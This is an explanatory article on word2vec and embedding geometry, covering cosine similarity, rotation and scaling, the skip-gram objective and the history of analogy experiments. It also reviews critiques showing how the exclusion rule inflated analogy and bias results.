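# Word2vec's linear analogies and meaningful distances, and what becomes of them in deeper neural networks

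## What are embeddings, and what could their directions, distances and axes mean?

An embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that a computer model uses to represent an item such as a word, an image or a document. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and a vector of three as a point in a room. Word embeddings usually have between 50 and 1,000 numbers, which is too many to draw, but points, lengths and angles work the same way.

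*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces the idea that a word's meaning could be a point in a space to the 1950s, long before neural networks made it popular. The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues described words by three ratings: how pleasant, how intense and how controlling the feeling is. On those scales, *heartbreak* is the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). In the same decade, the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings, which is now known as the distributional hypothesis. If they were right, a program can learn what words have in common from raw text, without ratings or a dictionary, by tracking which words appear near each other.

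Word2vec, a program by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google, does this. It is famous largely for the analogies reported in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), such as king − man + woman, which gives a vector closest to that of queen. Embeddings have since spread well beyond linguistics, and *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) calls them a standard tool in empirical economics.

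People often describe such a space as "meaningful", and the word can cover several quite different claims. Telling them apart takes a little geometry.

### Dot product, distance and cosine

The simplest word vectors are plain counts. Jurafsky and Martin count how often certain words appear near *pie* and near *computer* in Wikipedia. With those two counts as coordinates, *digital* is (5, 1670), *information* is (5, 3325) and *cherry* is (442, 2).

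The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For *digital* and *information* it is 5 × 5 + 1670 × 3325 = 5,552,775. For *digital* and *cherry* it is 5 × 442 + 1670 × 2 = 5,550. A large dot product means both vectors have large values in the same places. But the dot product also grows with the length of the vectors, and frequent words have long count vectors regardless of their meaning.

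Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. It works badly here, since *digital* is almost as far from *information* (1,655) as from *cherry* (1,724). *Information* has about twice as many *computer* neighbours as *digital*, and this alone puts the two words far apart.

Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

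$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine of *digital* and *information* is 1.00 after rounding, while that of *digital* and *cherry* is 0.01. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so distance and cosine rank all pairs in the same order of similarity. Researchers therefore often speak loosely of "distance" when they have computed a cosine.

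### Three properties that can come apart

The table shows four embeddings invented as an ideal case. The first coordinate is 1 for royalty and −1 for commoners, and the second is 1 for women and −1 for men. The right-hand column shows the same four points rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise around the origin.

| Word | Original position | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| king | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
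| queen | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| man | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| woman | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |

In the original picture, words with more similar meanings are closer together. *King* shares one of the two traits with *queen* and the other with *man*, and is 2 away from each. It shares neither with *woman*, which is 2.83 away.

Directions represent relations. The offsets *king* − *man* and *queen* − *woman* are both (2, 0), so adding (2, 0) to a commoner's vector gives the vector for the matching royal. The four points form a parallelogram, and *king* − *man* + *woman* equals (1, 1), which is exactly the vector for *queen*.

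Single axes also stand for concepts. A reader can tell from the second number alone whether the word refers to a woman or a man.

The rotation preserves the first two properties. All the distances stay the same, and the offsets king − man and queen − woman are still equal, at (1.41, 1.41), so the analogy still gives *queen*. But the first coordinate is now 1.41 for *king*, 0 for both *queen* and *man*, and −1.41 for *woman*. It mixes royalty with maleness, and neither coordinate in the right-hand column is enough on its own to tell which of the four words are royal or which are male.

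The vectors still contain all the same information. Royalty is now the diagonal direction, and taking the dot product of each vector with (0.71, 0.71) recovers it, giving 1 for *king* and *queen* and −1 for *man* and *woman*. This requires knowing which diagonal to use, whereas a meaningful axis can be found without searching, because each word's position along it is one of the numbers the model already stores.

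The same holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation never changes a Euclidean distance, and Freyaldenhoven uses this fact to prove what word embeddings preserve.

Distances can also lose their meaning while directions and axes keep theirs. If we multiply the second coordinate of the original picture by three, *king* is 6 away from *queen* but still 2 away from *man*, and the cosine of *king* and *man* rises from 0 to 0.8. The offsets still match and each axis keeps its meaning, but a difference in gender now counts for three times as much distance as a difference in rank. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) states the general rule that a reversible linear change of coordinates can alter distances and cosines but preserves the information in the vectors. This matters because training does not always determine the scale of each coordinate, according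 to *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024).

Whitening is a standard way to settle the scale. It is a linear change of coordinates that leaves the data centred on zero, uncorrelated and equally spread in every direction. It does not settle the rotation, because whitened data stay white however they are rotated, as Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer explain in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (2015). For example, the four words are already white in both columns of the table. Whitening would undo the stretch by three, but it gives no reason to prefer the column with readable axes to the one without.

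### How word2vec learns its vectors

Somebody chose the coordinates in the invented example, but word2vec learns them by starting from random vectors and adjusting them as it processes a text. One variant predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. The other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word, and most of the theory deals with this variant.

Jurafsky and Martin explain skip-gram with the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam, a". With *apricot* as the current word and a window of two words on each side, the neighbours are *tablespoon*, *of*, *jam* and *a*, and each forms a positive example with *apricot*. For every positive example, the program draws a few random words from the vocabulary, such as *aardvark* or *seven*, and pairs them with *apricot* as negative examples. The task is to distinguish the positive pairs from the negative ones.

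Each word has a word vector, used when it is the current word, and a context vector, used when it appears as a neighbour. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, offer a reason for using two vectors. Words rarely occur next to themselves, so the pair (*dog*, *dog*) should get a low score. With one vector per word, that score would be the dot product of the vector with itself, which is its squared length and can never be negative.

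Write $w$ for the word vector of *apricot*, $c$ for the context vector of *jam*, and $n_1,\dots,n_k$ for the context vectors of the $k$ random words. For this one positive example the program tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\log \sigma(w\cdot c)\;+\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log \sigma(-\,w\cdot n_i),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The dot product $w\cdot c$ is the pair's score, which can be any number, positive or negative. The function $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of how likely the pair is to be real. A score of 0 gives 0.5, 3 gives 0.95 and −3 gives 0.05. The logarithm is 0 for a probability of 1 and falls steeply as the probability nears 0. If *apricot* and *jam* have a score of 3, the first term is −0.05, and if they have a score of −3, it is −3.05. Raising the first term therefore means raising the dot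 product of true neighbours.

The second part has the same form with the sign reversed, summed over all $k$ random words. The minus inside $\sigma$ makes $\sigma(-w\cdot n_i)$ the probability that the pair is *not* real, so each term improves as the dot product with its random word decreases. The program adds up both parts for every word and each of its neighbours across the whole text.

Goldberg and Levy point out that without the random words, the program could succeed without learning anything about the words. It could give every word the same vector, long enough for all dot products to be around 40, and every pair would count as real with near certainty. The random pairs prevent this. The method treats them all as false, although some will be genuine neighbours by accident, and relies on such accidents being rare.

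Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) introduced this objective in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. They recommended 5 to 20 random words per true neighbour for small data sets and 2 to 5 for large ones. They drew the random words in proportion to each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4, which gives rare words somewhat more than their share. In a vocabulary of only two words, with frequencies of 0.99 and 0.01, the rarer one would come up 3% of the time instead of 1%. The exponent has no derivation, but it did better than plain frequencies or equal chances on every task they tried.

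In a single training step, the program adds a small multiple of *jam*'s context vector to *apricot*'s word vector and subtracts small multiples of the random words' context vectors. It adjusts the context vectors correspondingly. The multiple depends on how wrong the current estimate is. For *jam* it is proportional to $1-\sigma(w\cdot c)$, so a pair that already scores 3 hardly moves, and the multiple is about twenty times larger for a pair that scores −3. After training, most users keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors, though some add the two together.

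It is less obvious why this should produce any of the three properties. The objective contains only dot products between word vectors and context vectors. It has no term that compares two word vectors, and none for offsets or coordinates. There is at least an informal argument for distances. If *apricot* and *peach* both occur next to *jam*, *tree* and *ripe*, training pulls both their vectors towards the same context vectors, and so towards each other. Goldberg and Levy gave this argument but called it "very hand-wavy", and they wrote "We don't really know" in answer to why the method works.

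There is not even an informal argument that word2vec's axes should have meaning, since rotating all the word and context vectors together changes no dot product. Jurafsky and Martin say that the dimensions of such embeddings have no clear interpretation. The older vectors did have readable axes by construction, because Osgood's coordinates were rating scales and each coordinate of a count vector corresponds to a named word.

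### What a deep network adds

Once trained, word2vec is a table that gives a vector for each word. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes word2vec's encoders as lookup tables. The word *bank* has one entry, whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. Earlier neural language models had a hidden layer with a nonlinear function between the word vectors and the prediction. Mikolov and colleagues removed this layer because it took up most of the computing time. They accepted that the simpler model might represent the data less precisely so that they could train it on far more text.

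Deep networks keep such layers and stack many of them. A basic layer takes a vector $h$, multiplies it by a matrix $M$ of learned numbers, adds a learned vector $b$ and applies a nonlinear function $f$ to every coordinate of the result:

$$h_{\text{next}}=f(Mh+b)$$

A common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without $f$, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because multiplying by two matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by a single different matrix. $f$ also lets a layer change the geometry in ways that no rotation or stretch can. For example, applying ReLU to the turned picture in the table leaves *king* and *queen* where they are but moves both *man* and *woman* to (0, 0).

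The vector that comes out of a layer is a hidden state, and each of its coordinates is the output of one unit, or artificial neuron. In a network that classifies images, the input is a list of pixel values and every layer has a hidden state for the picture. In a language model there is a hidden state for each word at each layer. (Strictly, for each token, which may be a word or a piece of one.)

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. A transformer also begins by looking up a fixed vector for each word. Each block then changes that vector in two steps, adding the result of each step to the vector instead of replacing it. The first step, called attention, brings in information from other words through a weighted sum of vectors computed from their current states, with weights that depend on dot products. The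 second step passes each word's vector separately through a small network with one nonlinear layer. In the original transformer, the vectors had 512 coordinates and that layer had 2,048 units.

Attention makes a word's hidden states depend on the rest of the input, or only on the preceding words in models that work from left to right. The word *bank* has different hidden states after "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the" than in a sentence about a mortgage. So while word2vec has one vector for *bank*, a transformer with 96 blocks has one in its input table and 96 more for every sentence in which the word occurs. Anyone measuring a distance or an offset in such a network first has to choose which of these vectors to use.

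## What did the early experiments find?

### A parallelogram of animals

The idea of solving analogies with vectors is forty years older than word2vec. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, used a space built from human judgments instead of text. The psychologist Nancy Henley had asked people to rate every pair of 30 common mammals, from 0 for identical to 10 for maximally different. A computer program then searched for positions that put more similar animals closer together, and three dimensions gave a reasonable fit. The dimensions seemed to represent size, ferocity and humanness. But the ratings constrained only the distances between animals, so any rotation of the space would have fitted them equally well.

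In this space, the ideal answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" lies at the point C + B − A, which completes a parallelogram. Usually no animal is exactly at that point, so Rumelhart and Abrahamson predicted that people would tend to choose the animal closest to it. They gave 35 students 30 problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", each with four possible answers at increasing distances from the ideal point. The closest animal received 70.9% of the first choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

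Their second experiment was a harder test. If only the ideal point matters, two analogies that lead to the same point should get the same answers, even if they have no animal in common. One such pair was "Gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "Beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" Across 12 pairs the answers mostly agreed, but the differences were somewhat larger than chance would produce, and in one pair the answers differed greatly.

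In their third experiment, Rumelhart and Abrahamson invented three animals, the bof, the dax and the zuk, and assigned each a point in the space. They taught 25 people about these animals through analogies alone, such as "sheep is to cat as bof is to bear". The learners then rated how different each invented animal was from the 30 real ones. These ratings correlated with distance in the space at 0.95 for the bof, 0.90 for the dax and 0.92 for the zuk, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The bof's point lay between the elephant and the camel, and five learners described it as camel-sized.

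The same correlations for real animals ranged from 0.86 for the gorilla to 0.98 for the camel, but they are weaker evidence than those for the invented animals, because the program had positioned the real animals to fit the same ratings. The invented animals' ratings came from different people and were not used to build the space.

Rumelhart and Abrahamson did not expect the model to cover all of language. They asked where the word *animal* would go in a space of animals, and concluded that hierarchies of this kind need a richer structure. According to *Parallelograms revisited* (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020), few researchers took up the model in the following decades.

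### Offsets in the weights of a recurrent network

The parallelogram returned in 2013, in vectors learned from text. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, did not use word2vec. They took their vectors from a recurrent language model, a network that goes through a text one word at a time and predicts the next word. At each step $t$ it computes a hidden state:

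$$s(t)=f\big(U\,w(t)+W\,s(t-1)\big)$$

Here $w(t)$ is a list with a 1 in the current word's position and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying it by the matrix $U$ selects one column of $U$, which is the word's vector. The second term carries over information from earlier words, and $f$ is the same S-shaped function $\sigma$ that word2vec uses for its probabilities. The word vectors are therefore input weights of a nonlinear layer, not hidden states, and each word has only one vector.

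To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", Mikolov and colleagues scaled all vectors to length 1 and computed

$$y=x_b-x_a+x_c$$

The answer was the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to $y$. This is the 1973 rule applied to a whole vocabulary instead of four animals.

The test consisted of 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?". They covered adjectives (*good*, *better*, *best*), nouns (*year*, *years*, and *city*, *city's*) and verbs (*see*, *saw*, *sees*). An answer had to match one particular word out of tens of thousands, so guessing would score a small fraction of a percent. The best vectors, which had 1,600 dimensions and combined the vectors of several recurrent models, scored 39.6%. They did much better on verbs (62.2%) than on nouns (29.2%) or adjectives (23.9%).

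With 640 dimensions, the recurrent vectors scored 34.7%, against 11.3% for latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of how often each word occurs in each document. Both learned from the same 320 million words of broadcast news. This comparison slightly favors the recurrent model, because latent semantic analysis did best with 320 dimensions. At that size, the recurrent vectors still led, 28.5% to 16.5%.

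Mikolov and colleagues used king − man + woman to illustrate their method, but none of the 8,000 questions resembled it. Their evidence on meaning came from a different task. SemEval-2012, a competition for language-processing systems, supplied 69 test relations with three or four typical word pairs for each. One relation linked a collective noun to a member, as in *clothing* and *shirt*. The task was to rank other pairs, such as *dish* and *bowl*, by how well they fit the relation. Mikolov and colleagues scored each pair by how closely the offset rule predicted its second word.

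The 1,600-dimensional vectors reached an average rank correlation of 0.275 with the correct order, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier system and 0.149 for latent semantic analysis. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0. It was surprising that vectors trained only to predict words beat a purpose-built system, but 0.275 is a weak correlation. For most kinds of meaning, the offsets gave only a rough idea of which pairs belonged together.

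### Word2vec's 19,544 questions

Mikolov moved to Google, where he and new colleagues built word2vec with these offsets in mind. Their first word2vec paper included a larger test, with 10,675 questions about grammar and 8,869 about meaning. Of the five types of questions about meaning, four concerned places (two sets of capitals, currencies, and American cities with their states), and the fifth paired male and female words such as *brother* and *sister*. They made the questions by combining pairs, so a list of 68 cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions.

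The scoring was strict enough to count a synonym of the expected answer as a mistake, but the program made it more lenient by excluding the question's three words from the candidates.

The most useful comparison for the question of depth used four kinds of model, all trained on the same 320 million words with 640-dimensional vectors. One was CBOW (continuous bag of words), the averaging variant of word2vec.

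| Model | Nonlinear hidden layer? | Questions about meaning | Grammatical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Yes | 9% | 36% |
| Feed-forward network | Yes | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | No | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | No | 55% | 59% |

On meaning, CBOW, which has no hidden layer, scored only one point higher than the feed-forward network, which has one. The large gap was between CBOW and skip-gram, the two word2vec variants, and neither has a hidden layer. These scores are therefore little evidence that a hidden layer damages the offsets. Mikolov and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for the recurrent network, attributing its poor results to the direct connection between its word vectors and a nonlinear layer.

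The models also had different prediction tasks. The recurrent and feed-forward networks used only preceding words, while both versions of word2vec used words on either side. The table therefore cannot isolate the effect of the missing layer.

The simpler design was certainly faster, which allowed training with larger vectors and more text. Increasing both improved accuracy much more than increasing either alone. On questions limited to common words, CBOW vectors with 50 dimensions scored 13.4% after training on 24 million words. Using 32 times as much text raised the score to 23.2%, using 600 dimensions raised it to 24.0%, and doing both raised it to 50.4%.

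Trained on six billion words with 1,000-dimensional vectors, skip-gram answered 65.6% of the full question set correctly and CBOW 63.7%. A feed-forward network trained on the same words scored 50.8%, but its vectors had only 100 dimensions because training with 1,000 would have taken too long. Even with 100, training took 14 days on 180 processor cores, compared with two and a half days on 125 cores for skip-gram.

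A smaller skip-gram model completed Paris − France + Italy with *Rome*. It matched *zinc* with *Zn* and *gold* with *Au*, but gave *plutonium* instead of *U* for *uranium*. For the counterpart of Japan's sushi, it gave *bratwurst* for Germany, *pizza* for the USA and *tapas* for France. Wrong answers tended to be of the right general kind, which suggests that the vectors had captured the topic better than the exact relation.

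Accuracy also rose by about 10 percentage points when Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets from ten example pairs instead of using just one. Averaging would have made no difference if every pair had shared exactly the same offset, so the offsets were noisy versions of a common direction.

### Adding words to make phrases

Word2vec vectors could also be combined by addition alone. In the second word2vec paper, Mikolov and colleagues first gave phrases whose words occur together unusually often, such as *Volga River*, their own vectors, as if each phrase were a single word. They then added the vectors of two words and looked for the closest entries. *Czech* + *currency* was close to *koruna*, and *French* + *actress* was close to *Juliette Binoche*. They likened addition to the logical AND, since it picks out entries that fit the contexts of both words.

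The four entries closest to the sum of the vectors for *Russian* and *river* were *Moscow*, *Volga River*, *upriver* and *Russia*. Only *Volga River* names a Russian river, and the other three are each related to just one of the two words. Mikolov and colleagues gave five such sums as illustrations but did not report how accurate addition was in general.

"Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality" tested analogies between phrases, such as "Montreal is to Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to what?", where the answer is the ice hockey team Toronto Maple Leafs. Its best model answered 72% of 3,218 such questions correctly after training on about 33 billion words, and 66% after training on six billion.

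### How good was the evidence on distances?

Distances received much less testing than offsets. The first word2vec paper says its analogy test measures "word similarity", but each question tests one particular relation between words rather than how alike two words are. Earlier papers had usually printed a few words with their nearest neighbours and left readers to judge. Mikolov and colleagues thought this was not demanding enough, since it is easy to show that *France* is close to *Italy*.

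The second paper nevertheless printed such a list. The nearest neighbours of *graffiti* were *spray paint*, the misspelling *grafitti* and *taggers* in word2vec, but *cheesecake*, *gossip* and *dioramas* in an older network's vectors. For *Havel*, word2vec gave *Vaclav Havel*, *president Vaclav Havel* and *Velvet Revolution*. Word2vec's neighbours are obviously better, but it had learned from about 30 billion words, a hundred to a thousand times more than the older models usually had. Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged that this explained part of the difference.

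Neither paper compared distances with people's similarity ratings. Among the experiments described here, only the 1973 study did, and its space itself came from human ratings. Its correlations support the general idea that distance can represent dissimilarity, but they aren't evidence that a program can learn such distances from text. In 2013, the evidence that word2vec could do this consisted of examples.

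### Arithmetic with faces

Two years later, the same arithmetic worked on pictures. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a pair of networks on about 350,000 photographs of faces. One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image. The other learns to distinguish these images from real photographs, and the generator learns to produce images that pass as real. The photographs had no labels to indicate, for example, who was smiling.

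Each generated face comes from one input vector, which Radford and colleagues call Z. They collected faces of smiling women, neutral women and neutral men, and computed

$$Z_{\text{smiling woman}}-Z_{\text{neutral woman}}+Z_{\text{neutral man}}$$

The generator turned the result into an image of a smiling man. Doing the same arithmetic directly on the pixels gave a noisy overlap of faces, because the faces were not aligned.

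The arithmetic was unstable when Radford and colleagues used one face per concept, but consistent when they averaged the input vectors of three. This is probably because a single face also has a particular pose, hairstyle and background, and averaging partly cancels these differences. The researchers also made a "turn" vector from the averages of four faces looking left and four looking right. Adding portions of this vector to the input vectors of other faces turned their heads.

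The evidence for faces is weaker in one respect than the evidence for words. A program can mark thousands of word analogies because each has one correct answer in a large vocabulary, whereas Radford and colleagues judged the faces by eye and gave no success rate. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the smile experiment on a newer image generator and used the same method to move brown, curly hair from a man to a woman, but it also gave no count of failures.

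The face results are evidence that deep networks can have meaningful directions, as shallow models like word2vec do. The generator is a deep network with a nonlinear function after each layer, yet adding the same vector to its input changed different faces in much the same way. However, Radford and colleagues did this arithmetic only on the input, not on the hidden states.

### What researchers concluded

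Mikolov and colleagues drew large conclusions from these results in the two word2vec papers. They wrote that basic arithmetic on word vectors could yield "a non-obvious degree of language understanding". They also plotted countries and their capitals, which lined up in roughly parallel pairs, and took this as a sign that the model organises concepts automatically, since its training included no explicit information about what a capital is. They expected the vectors to help with machine translation, search and question answering, and to help add missing facts to databases.

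"Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality" also addresses the objection that word2vec's analogies are linear only because the model itself is nearly linear. It notes that vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly nonlinear, also get better at analogies with more training data, and suggests that nonlinear models "have a preference for a linear structure" too. This was a bold extrapolation, since the evidence came from the input weights of networks with a single hidden layer.

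The experiments on words tested directions thoroughly and distances a little. Nobody tried to interpret individual coordinates, and word2vec's founding papers provide no basis for the idea that its axes are meaningful.

For psychologists, the results revived the parallelogram as a theory of how people think. Peterson and colleagues tested it with modern word vectors and found that it predicted people's most common answers to analogies fairly well. The cruder rule of picking words close to one of the words in the question better predicted the full range of answers. People's judgments also broke rules that any distance must obey. Distance is the same in both directions, for example, but people's ratings of how similar two relations are can depend on which relation comes first.

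Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, argue that the problem here may lie more in people's answers than in the theory. They used GloVe, a 2014 set of word vectors also derived from counts of neighbouring words. When they ranked its 2.2 million words by closeness to the ideal point, 78% of people's answers were in the top 0.1%. When they ranked the words by closeness to the question's third word alone, the figure rose to 84%.

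But recognising a good analogy is a different task from producing one. Liu and colleagues had people rate 4,048 analogies, some completed by people and others by language models. When a model's answer made the two offsets more parallel than the human answer did, it tended to get the better rating. This effect is reliable but small, with a correlation of 0.19 between ratings and how parallel the offsets were. Model answers that were closer to the third word had no such advantage. The results give some support to the 1973 theory as an account of which analogies people find good, but most of the variation in ratings must come from something else.

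## How much of the analogy result came from the way it was tested?

Word2vec's analogy scores depend on excluding the words in the question from the possible answers. The program looks for the word closest to king − man + woman, other than *king*, *man* and *woman*. This is reasonable for solving a puzzle, since hardly anyone would answer "king", but less so for measuring geometry, because the excluded words may be the closest ones.

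Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often this happens. He trained word2vec on Wikipedia and other web text and used the same 19,544 questions as Mikolov and colleagues, which have the form "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?" When he allowed the question's own words as answers, the closest word was the one in *king*'s position in 93% of cases and the one in *woman*'s position in another 5%. So the typical result of king − man + woman is *king*, and at most 2% of the answers could have been right.

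### Right answers without a parallelogram

The rule can turn a wrong answer into a correct one. Suppose a flat map has *screaming* one kilometre north of *scream*, and the next closest word, *shout*, three kilometres east of *scream*. The example pair is *debug* and *debugging*. If the relation had a constant offset, *debugging* would also be one kilometre north of *debug*, but suppose it is one kilometre east. Taking that step from *scream* leads to a point one kilometre from *scream*, 1.4 from *screaming* and two from *shout*. *Scream* is the closest word, but the rule removes it, so the program answers *screaming*. The answer counts as correct even though the step from *debug* to *debugging* is at right angles to the step from *scream* to *screaming*.

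Even a step due south would give the right answer, because it ends two kilometres from *screaming* and more than three from *shout*. This only requires that the offset is short and that the right answer is b's nearest neighbour.

Linzen tested the idea with deliberately weakened methods. One ignored the example pair and returned the nearest neighbour of b. It scored 0.70 on plurals, where 1 means every answer was right. Another subtracted the offset instead of adding it, which should lead away from the answer, but it still scored 0.45. High scores on plurals are therefore mostly evidence that singular nouns are close to their plurals, as *banana* is to *bananas*.

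Plurals were the extreme case. In the vectors with the best overall score, the proper method averaged 0.60 over the whole test, and the nearest-neighbour method averaged 0.24. The proper method did better in every category, so the offsets contributed something, but the margin varied widely.

He also reversed the questions. Accuracy on American cities fell from 0.69 to 0.17 when the program had to go from state to city instead of from city to state. An exact parallelogram would work in both directions, because if the step from *Chicago* to *Illinois* equals the step from *Sacramento* to *California*, the same step backwards leads from *California* to *Sacramento*. Part of the reason for the drop is that many cities share a state, and two cities in Illinois cannot have exactly the same offset to *Illinois* unless their vectors are identical.

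This does not explain why accuracy on well-known capitals fell from 0.90 to 0.53, since each of those countries has only one capital. Across the categories, changes in the offset method's score correlated with changes in the nearest-neighbour score at 0.72. A country may be its capital's nearest neighbour without the capital being the country's nearest neighbour, and this difference affects the test's results.

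Real word vectors don't quite match the picture of a short step on a map, however. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) found in *Analogies minus analogy test* that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Two words that far apart can still be close neighbours in 300 dimensions, though they would hardly be so on a flat map. Random vectors in that many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so two of length 1 are about 1.41 apart. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 are only 1 apart, which is close by comparison.

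Fournier and colleagues explain the return of b without assuming short offsets. Write $o_a$ for a* − a and $o_b$ for b* − b. If all word vectors have length 1, the right answer b* is closer than b to the computed point only if

$$o_a\cdot o_b \;>\; 1-\cos(b,b^*)$$

The right-hand side is half the squared length of $o_b$. So if the two offsets are equally long, whatever that length is, *queen* ranks above *king* only if the cosine between the offsets exceeds 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. In Google's published word2vec vectors, even the most regular type of relation that Fournier and colleagues tested had an average cosine of only about 0.3. The exclusion rule makes this weak agreement look much stronger because it removes the word the calculation started from from the possible answers.

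### Computer programmers and homemakers

The same rule shaped the best-known evidence of prejudice in word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the offset method to produce the title analogy of their 2016 paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* In *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (2020), Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot agree that word vectors contain human biases but argue that analogies are a poor way to measure them.

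When Nissim and colleagues removed the exclusion rule, the answer changed from *homemaker* to *computer programmer*. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" was *nurse* with the rule and *doctor* without it. The rule forbids *doctor*, the most obviously unbiased answer, so it is unfair to call the vectors biased for not giving it.

But the answer *doctor* is also weak evidence that the word vectors are free of gender bias, because the method would probably have given it anyway. Without the rule against repeating words from the question, the method tends to repeat one whatever the subject is. Nissim and colleagues found that accuracy on the standard analogy questions fell from 74% to 21% for this reason when the rule was removed.

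(The 21% is much higher than Linzen's results allow. The two studies used different vectors, and Google's came from far more text, which may explain the gap.)

Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a method that takes only a pair such as *he* and *she* and lists other word pairs with a similar offset. It accepts a pair only if the distance between its two words is at most 1. They searched only the 50,000 most frequent words, which left out *gynecologist*, the 51,839th word, and *computer programmer*, the 57,255th. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the method gives *midwife* with the original settings and *gynecologist* with the full vocabulary. Other settings give *nurse*, *doctors* or *woman*.

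*Gynecologist* is ambiguous, since it may reflect the patients' gender rather than the doctor's. If *dog* replaces *woman* in the question, the offset method gives *veterinarian*, even with the rule switched off, and here the link is clearly that dogs are the patients.

People who look for a biased answer can also easily find one. In 2019, Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but they had accidentally entered the question the wrong way round and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had picked "police" from a list of top answers because it fitted the bias they expected. They corrected the mistake in later versions, but in five of the six new examples in the next version, a word from the question would have ranked above the reported answer if such words had been allowed as answers.

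Nissim and colleagues cite several studies that found bias by other methods, so the general finding does not depend on these analogies. In one of those studies, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) compared their results with the actual numbers of men and women in different jobs. But the analogies cannot support a claim about the size of a bias or about a particular stereotype. Nissim and colleagues suspect that the analogies exaggerated some biases and hid others.

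### Measuring the offsets directly

The regularities could exist even if the test for them is bad, so Fournier and colleagues compared the offsets themselves. They used BATS, a test set with 40 relations and 50 word pairs for each. Their first measure is the average cosine between all the offsets in a relation.

This average can be high even if the vectors don't match each country with its own capital. Suppose all countries are in one region of the space and all capitals in another. Every step from a country to a capital then points in roughly the same direction, including steps between pairs that don't match, such as *France* to *London* and *China* to *Ottawa*. A high average would then show only that countries differ from capitals.

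Their other measure, the pairing consistency score, addresses this. They shuffled the second words within a relation 50 times, so that every first word had a wrong partner, and calculated the cosines between the resulting wrong offsets. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between two true offsets is higher than one between two wrong offsets. It is 0.5 if correct pairing makes no difference and 1 if the true offsets are always more parallel.

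| Type of relation | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency | Analogy accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (singular and plural) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 69% | 10% |
| Word formation (*teach*, *teacher*) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 16% | 0.5% |
| Facts (capitals, animal sounds) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 20% | 20% |
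| Word meaning (synonyms, opposites) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 6% | 0.6% |

Fournier and colleagues conclude that word vectors do contain linguistic regularities and that researchers should abandon the standard test. Their results support the first conclusion strongly for inflection and moderately for word formation. For factual relations, shuffling barely reduces the average cosine, so most of the apparent regularity comes from the separation of the two groups of words. The average even rose to 0.26 when the researchers combined first and second words from different factual relations. Synonyms and opposites show almost no regularity.

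These are averages over several relations of each type, so capitals may well be more regular than animal sounds. Oddly, accuracy on facts does not fall without the rule. A likely reason is that BATS includes relations such as country and language. When two countries share a language, the right answer is already in the question.

The direct measure can also reverse the ranking of sets of vectors. Numberbatch, which combines text with a database of general knowledge, scored 36% on inflection in the standard test, compared with 69% for word2vec, but its pairing consistency was higher, at 0.924 against 0.851. Linzen had similarly found that, of his own sets of word2vec vectors, the one trained with a window of two words on each side had the lowest overall score but the largest advantage over the nearest-neighbour method.

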